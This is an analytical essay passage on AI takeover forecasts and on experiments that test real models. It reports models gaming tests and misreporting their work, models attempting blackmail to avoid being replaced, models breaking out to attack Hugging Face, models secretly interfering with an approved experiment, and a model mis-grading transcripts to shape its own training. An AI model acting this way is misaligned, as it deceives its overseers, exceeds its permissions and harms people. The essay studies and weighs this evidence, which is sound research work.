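| Months from the start | Doublings | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 8 hours |
| 29 | 10 | about 6 working weeks |
| 40 | 20 | about 130 working years |
| 43 | 30 | about 134,000 working years |
| 45 | unlimited | infinite |

With a constant doubling time, the horizon after 45 months would be only about six working weeks, not counting any speedup the model adds from AIs helping with the research.

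The starting point therefore affects the result surprisingly little. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date in the simulation was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also fixed the reduction at 10%, without allowing for uncertainty.

The blogger titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points available from METR. Both matched the points closely, so the data weren't enough to tell which curve was right. For 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

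The team preferred a second model, which started from the date when AIs would match the best humans on a set of machine learning research tasks. They had fitted a curve to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. titotal also showed that a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph didn't represent the model well, withdrew one of the arguments for accelerating growth, and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He still thought accelerating growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also defended adjusting the numbers by intuition, since nobody has data on some of the most important factors. His revised model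 had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

titotal wins on how much the model could support. Its output depended heavily on a curve that the forecasters had picked with little evidence, and the more than 100 people who commented on the story mostly didn't look at the timelines model. Lifland estimated that it had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario. But the story's dates didn't come mainly from the model either. The team worked on both at the same time and used the timelines model largely as a check on their judgement. One reader observed that informed people's intuitions are a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of existing trends, and that the presentation had made it hard to tell which one readers were getting.

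### Checking the dates

Kokotajlo already had something of a track record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that grew out of the workshop where others wrote about characters. Writing it this way made him ask how chatbots would answer questions about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that customers would then demand more personality.

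Alexander wrote that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his assessment isn't independent. Kokotajlo says he got a number of things wrong, and that dozens of other people could have done as well if they had written down their expectations. The post is some evidence that he understood the field, but it doesn't test his ideas about takeover because it stops at 2026. In the copy of *AI 2027* that he posted on LessWrong, he admitted that he had meant to continue the earlier post to AGI but "chickened out".

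An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that *AI 2027*'s predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

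The project graded the story again in August 2026, in a post by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These are some of the results from the two assessments:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AIs score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
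| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China's government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | The team saw no sign of this |
| The leading company is secure against major criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | The team thought OpenAI and Anthropic fell short |

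In August the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. Some of the increase from 65% may have come from the team dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, from the test. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team used showed no increase.

Using a single figure for pace also assumes that the world is following the story's path at a different speed. That works for revenue or test scores, which can rise faster or slower, but it works badly for an event like the Chinese government merging the country's AI efforts, which may never happen. The project therefore graded such events separately.

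The team's expectations moved later and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. Coding agents then improved so quickly that Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). In August his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although all three used the same model.

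The biggest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the story. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expected that companies would probably have an AI that could replace their human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

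The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that people should expect faster progress but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation instead of one possibility. METR's range is wide enough to allow this disagreement, since 1.3 times and 3 times would lead to quite different dates.

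Marcus predicted that systems like Agent-1 would remain demonstrations that still needed debugging "for years". By September 2025, customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent at a rate of more than $500 million a year. He was closer to right about the end of 2025, when AIs helped a great deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research.

Underestimating AI was the more common mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AIs would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they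 reached 94% by September.

Some forecasters did reasonably well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were too low on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AIs reached 82%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and AIs reached 81%.

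By its authors' own grading, *AI 2027* predicted events somewhat too soon, which is roughly the mistake Todd found among company leaders. That is a good result for such a specific story, and much better than the critics who called the whole timeline science fiction had reason to expect. People should therefore give the authors' next forecasts about capabilities more weight.

### One history, two endings

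The predictions in *AI 2027* that people can check by December 2026 concern capabilities, money, security and politics. The story's race and slowdown endings share all of these events and split only later. The shared events are therefore equally probable under either ending (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even if every prediction up to now had come true, that would give no reason to prefer one ending to the other.

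Accurate forecasts can still make a takeover more likely overall, because a takeover requires powerful AI:

P(takeover soon) = P(superhuman AI soon) × P(takeover, if it arrives)

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving within a few years, and a 10% chance of taking over if it does. The overall chance of takeover is then 2%. If revenue figures and test scores persuade that person to raise the first number to 60%, the overall chance rises to 6%, even though the chance of takeover if the AI arrives is still 10%. A company leader who expects AI to advance just as fast but turn out well could cite the same evidence.

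A few of the story's checkable predictions concern how AIs behave. In late 2025, Agent-1 often flatters its researchers, and in a few staged demonstrations it lies to get better ratings. The story also predicted that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project listed Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had prompted some of it. Flattery and lying for ratings show that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't want. But Agent-1 behaves this way in both endings, so these predictions don't help show which ending is more likely either.

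In their November update, Lifland and his co-authors wrote that companies aren't on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and they called for a pause. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress gives people a reason to settle sooner whether companies are on track, but it doesn't measure what goals such an AI would have.

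## Do experiments on real models replace the stories?

Experiments on real models now support some of the parables' claims better than the parables do. Researchers have repeatedly seen AIs get high scores without doing the work, and in some cases the AI could explain that nobody wanted this. Most of the evidence for worse behaviour, such as blackmail, comes from staged tests, in which researchers place a real model in an invented situation and record what it does. A staged test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is outside the test. No experiment has tested whether AI could cause human extinction.

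Anyone explaining how a network can learn the wrong lesson can now cite a real experiment instead of the legend of the tanks and the weather. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes 2018 work in which John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks learned to recognize scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero wrote the overview for MIRI, which argues that AI is extremely dangerous, but most of the results he cites come from other organizations.

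### High scores

How often a model engages in reward hacking depends heavily on the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. When METR asked it for a fast program, for example, o3 copied the answer the scoring program had already computed. METR suggested o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because those tasks were harder. People doing the same tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. A few had started the clock late.

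In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five models for cheating on tests of hacking skill. In each test, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tried to break the rules or go outside the task, which it counts as cheating whether or not the attempt succeeds.

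The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. One measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The table combines AISI's rates, from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, with the lowest and highest of the Gray Swan rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks, so their rates can't be compared directly.

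| Model | Tester | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AISI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan | 62.8% |

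Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan's reason is that agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If a model cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, and each is independent, it has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%.

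More capable models don't clearly cheat more. AISI found no trend in either direction, and thought the details of a model's training mattered more than its ability. The studies Rogero lists conflict. One found that cheating rises with capability except among GPT models, another that it rises except among Claude models, and a third that it falls.

Models also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test broke out onto the internet and attacked several targets, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to find the answers.

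In Colonel Hamilton's story, a drone attacked whatever stood between it and its points. Real systems did something similar at Hugging Face, though they harmed computers and nobody died. People who want to show that a machine can attack outsiders to improve its score can now cite this case, but one striking incident doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

### Knowing what people want

A machine may cheat because it has misunderstood its instructions, or because it has understood them and does something else. Early cases of reward hacking aren't evidence of the second. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. METR points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted a race.

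Modern language models can describe what their users want. After o3 had planned to copy the scoring program's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each. The results, which Rogero reproduces as percentages, were:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
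|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's researchers | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, the differences between these numbers could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating, which would be surprising if o3 had simply not known that cheating was unwelcome.

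METR offers a milder explanation. A model might treat its tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, and o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was made up. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

AISI found a similar mixture. When its researchers asked models about actions that had broken the rules, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and may sometimes have sincerely thought the actions were allowed. In other runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it. A single cheating rate doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

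These results support half of Pinker's objection to the paperclip story. He argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to work out what people meant, and o3 often could. But he was wrong to expect that understanding what people meant would be enough to make an AI do it. The results fit Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and doesn't care, although "doesn't care" is a stronger description than is needed for a model that copies an answer.

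They fit less well with Yudkowsky's later account of the paperclip maximizer, in which training leaves a machine with a goal that nobody chose. The nearest real case in Rogero's overview is from 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced the habit to a scoring model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Later models then learned from those answers.

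The scores rewarded goblins, though nobody chose them. This is an outer alignment failure, in which people give a machine the wrong goal, as in Bostrom's factory. Most reward hacking is also an outer alignment failure. In another experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, gave o3 conflicting information about what users wanted and what the grader would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly favored what the grader would reward.

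So far, the evidence suggests that training pushes models toward whatever gets a high score. That can be dangerous when the score rewards the wrong thing, but this danger differs from the one in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". If training usually left models with arbitrary goals, there would be less reason to expect them to pursue high scores so persistently. A model might still pursue high scores as a means to some other goal, and these experiments can't rule that out.

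### An invented company

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which *Fortune* covered in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). In the main scenario, Anthropic gave a model access to an invented company's emails, which showed that the model would soon be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or try blackmail.

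Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies across its scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to an executive's death. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

A staged test is therefore part fiction and part observation. Anthropic made up the company, the affair and the lack of other options, but it didn't write the models' responses. The responses refute the claim that a commercial model would never try blackmail unless someone told it to. For the frequency in real use, people need two numbers:

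P(blackmail) = P(the situation arises) × P(blackmail, if it arises)

The study measured only how often the model attempts blackmail once the situation arises, and it probably overestimated that rate because, as Anthropic pointed out, real work offers many more alternatives. How often the situation arises matters just as much. Suppose it arises once in 10 million sessions and the model then attempts blackmail 96% of the time. In a billion sessions, there would be about 96 attempts. Quoting only the 96% makes the danger sound nearly certain. People who call the scenario unrealistic may also forget that even a rare situation can arise many times across so many sessions.

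*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, criticizes research on AI scheming and compares it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In one famous case, the chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have noticed some water and then a bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the AI research also relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, and describes models' behaviour in terms of human intentions without enough reason.

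The criticism is weakest against claims that something can happen, which need only one well-documented case. It is much stronger against claims about what usually happens or why. To learn why a model did something, researchers have to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did this in the grading experiment that had moved Miller. They used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help surveil citizens. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the right grade was always "non-compliant". They varied only what the prompt said the grades would be used for. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of its responses when the right grade would help train future models not to refuse. That rate fell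 to 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence, and to 16.7% when the wrong grade would have that effect instead.

Many of the wrong grades depended on a loophole. Some models reasoned that refusing a wicked order complied with Anthropic's more general rules. When Lynch and colleagues closed the loophole with a strict definition of "compliant", Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, and in about three-quarters of responses it gave no valid grade, usually because it declined to grade. The other Claude models still gave the wrong grade in 6.7% to 23.3% of responses. These remaining errors are better evidence than the original 85.6% that a model sometimes understands an instruction and doesn't follow it.

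Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong grades, even under the looser definition. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the difference doesn't show that the other models are more honest.

### Looking for trouble

Lynch and colleagues also ran longer scenarios, 20 times for each model. In one, a model working for an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, though all ten sometimes interfered openly.

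Each of those ten models had only 20 runs. A model that interferes secretly 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs, so finding no cases doesn't establish that the behaviour is rare.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for interesting failures, and they kept adjusting this scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn against using the results to rank models. Yudkowsky's complaint about selection applies in a weaker form, because the researchers didn't choose the outcomes, though they did choose which situations to write and which transcripts to feature. The counts from all 20 runs correct for the choice of transcripts but not for the choice of situation.

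Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that its suspicion affected its behavior. A model that suspects a test could behave better than usual, or it could do what it thinks the scenario calls for.

In another scenario, the danger came from models obeying the user. The founder of a failed start-up asked a model to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder and later disobeyed him by warning the investors. Neither the paperclip maximizer nor the Outcome Pump covers the case of a machine that does what a dishonest user intends.

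### Playing the villain

The models in these tests were trained on human writing that included stories in which an AI turns on its makers. A model that resorts to blackmail when threatened with replacement may therefore be imitating those stories. If so, its behaviour can't independently confirm them.

Anthropic now thinks something like this happened. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude had treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered situations where it could use software tools, so it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how an AI behaves in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change what the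 AI stands to gain, so the difference suggests the role it was playing mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and the misbehaviour became less common. Training on a larger collection that also included documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

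The remedy's success doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues call fiction the most likely source of the model's expectations, but these experiments didn't remove fiction from the original training data.

A more direct test requires controlling the text a model is trained on from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on differing amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them.

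This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence how AI models behave, at least models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Tice and colleagues studied discussion of AI in general, so the effect might come from serious essays warning that AIs will deceive their makers as well as from novels and films.

The blackmail results therefore give less support to instrumental convergence than they first seemed to. If a model protecting its goal would try blackmail 96% of the time, and a model continuing a familiar plot would do so just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so we can't tell from the blackmail which kind of model it is.

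Reward hacking is less open to this doubt. The 1998 program that rode its simulated bicycle in circles was not trained on stories, and it still exploited a badly designed reward.

In the interview for jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models that read *AI 2027* might conclude that taking over is what models do. He answered that a company is building AI in the wrong way if its AI would take over because of stories in its training data. He compared such an AI to a Moon rocket with raccoons living in its machinery. The builders should remove the raccoons, he said, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. Likewise, he thought the company should remove *AI 2027* from the training data but still distrust the AI.

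Kokotajlo's reply is sound advice about safety. A person blackmailed by an AI is no better off if the AI learned to do it from a novel, and a system that picks up one bad role from its training data may pick up others. But the reply does not solve the problem of evidence, because a model can be too unreliable to trust without having the goals that the parables describe.

Later results partly support his distrust. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They also found that training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%, but to about 3% when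 the AI also explained its reasons. A good score on a well-known test can mean that developers have fixed little beyond the behaviour in that test.

### A Moon that doesn't move

None of these experiments tests the parables' most serious claim, that a very powerful machine with the wrong goal would kill everyone. Nobody could run such an experiment safely. Researchers could instead study a simplified model, such as a small simulated world or a set of equations, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that a simple model may be unable to test the claim either.

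They explain the problem with a story about Alice, who has built a rocket and aimed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob can't check his argument with a model in which the Moon stays still, however well it represents the rocket. The model can be imperfect, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on.

The claim they examine is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They write out a typical argument for it, much as Norton recommends for thought experiments, and ask what a model would need in order to test each premise:

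| Premise | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| People can't state their values perfectly | Things such as happiness and harm must be made up of simpler parts, so that a goal can get them wrong |
| A machine with a flawed goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | The machine must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome must represent human extinction |
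| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough machine | There must be some way around them, such as other agents it can influence or possibilities its designers didn't foresee |

A simulated world with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" fails the first requirement, because nobody could specify the goal badly by accident. Anthropic's invented company contains people the model can influence, but the model can't take the world apart, and no outcome represents the end of humanity.

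Kovarik and colleagues add that the people who build the model must at least try to make it accurate. A proof also requires that experts can work out the machine's best strategy, but each of the other requirements complicates the model and makes a proof harder. The real world meets all the other requirements, but experts can't work out the machine's best strategy there. Experiments might have to use increasingly powerful AI, which would itself be dangerous if the claim is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

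This would help explain why the argument is so hard to falsify, a complaint Barnett and his co-authors made about Yudkowsky and Soares, but it wouldn't make the argument more likely to be true. It also limits what sceptics can conclude, because a simulated world's survival isn't reassuring if the simulation leaves out the possibility of dismantling that world.

Kovarik and colleagues are right to say "might", since they haven't proved that every adequate model must be too complicated. They also accept that researchers could split the question and study its parts separately. Reward hacking already bears on the first premise, and the attack on Hugging Face bears on the fourth, though the machines involved were far from all-powerful. For the third, researchers can study how much damage people and their environment could survive, and they don't have to build a machine that would cause it.
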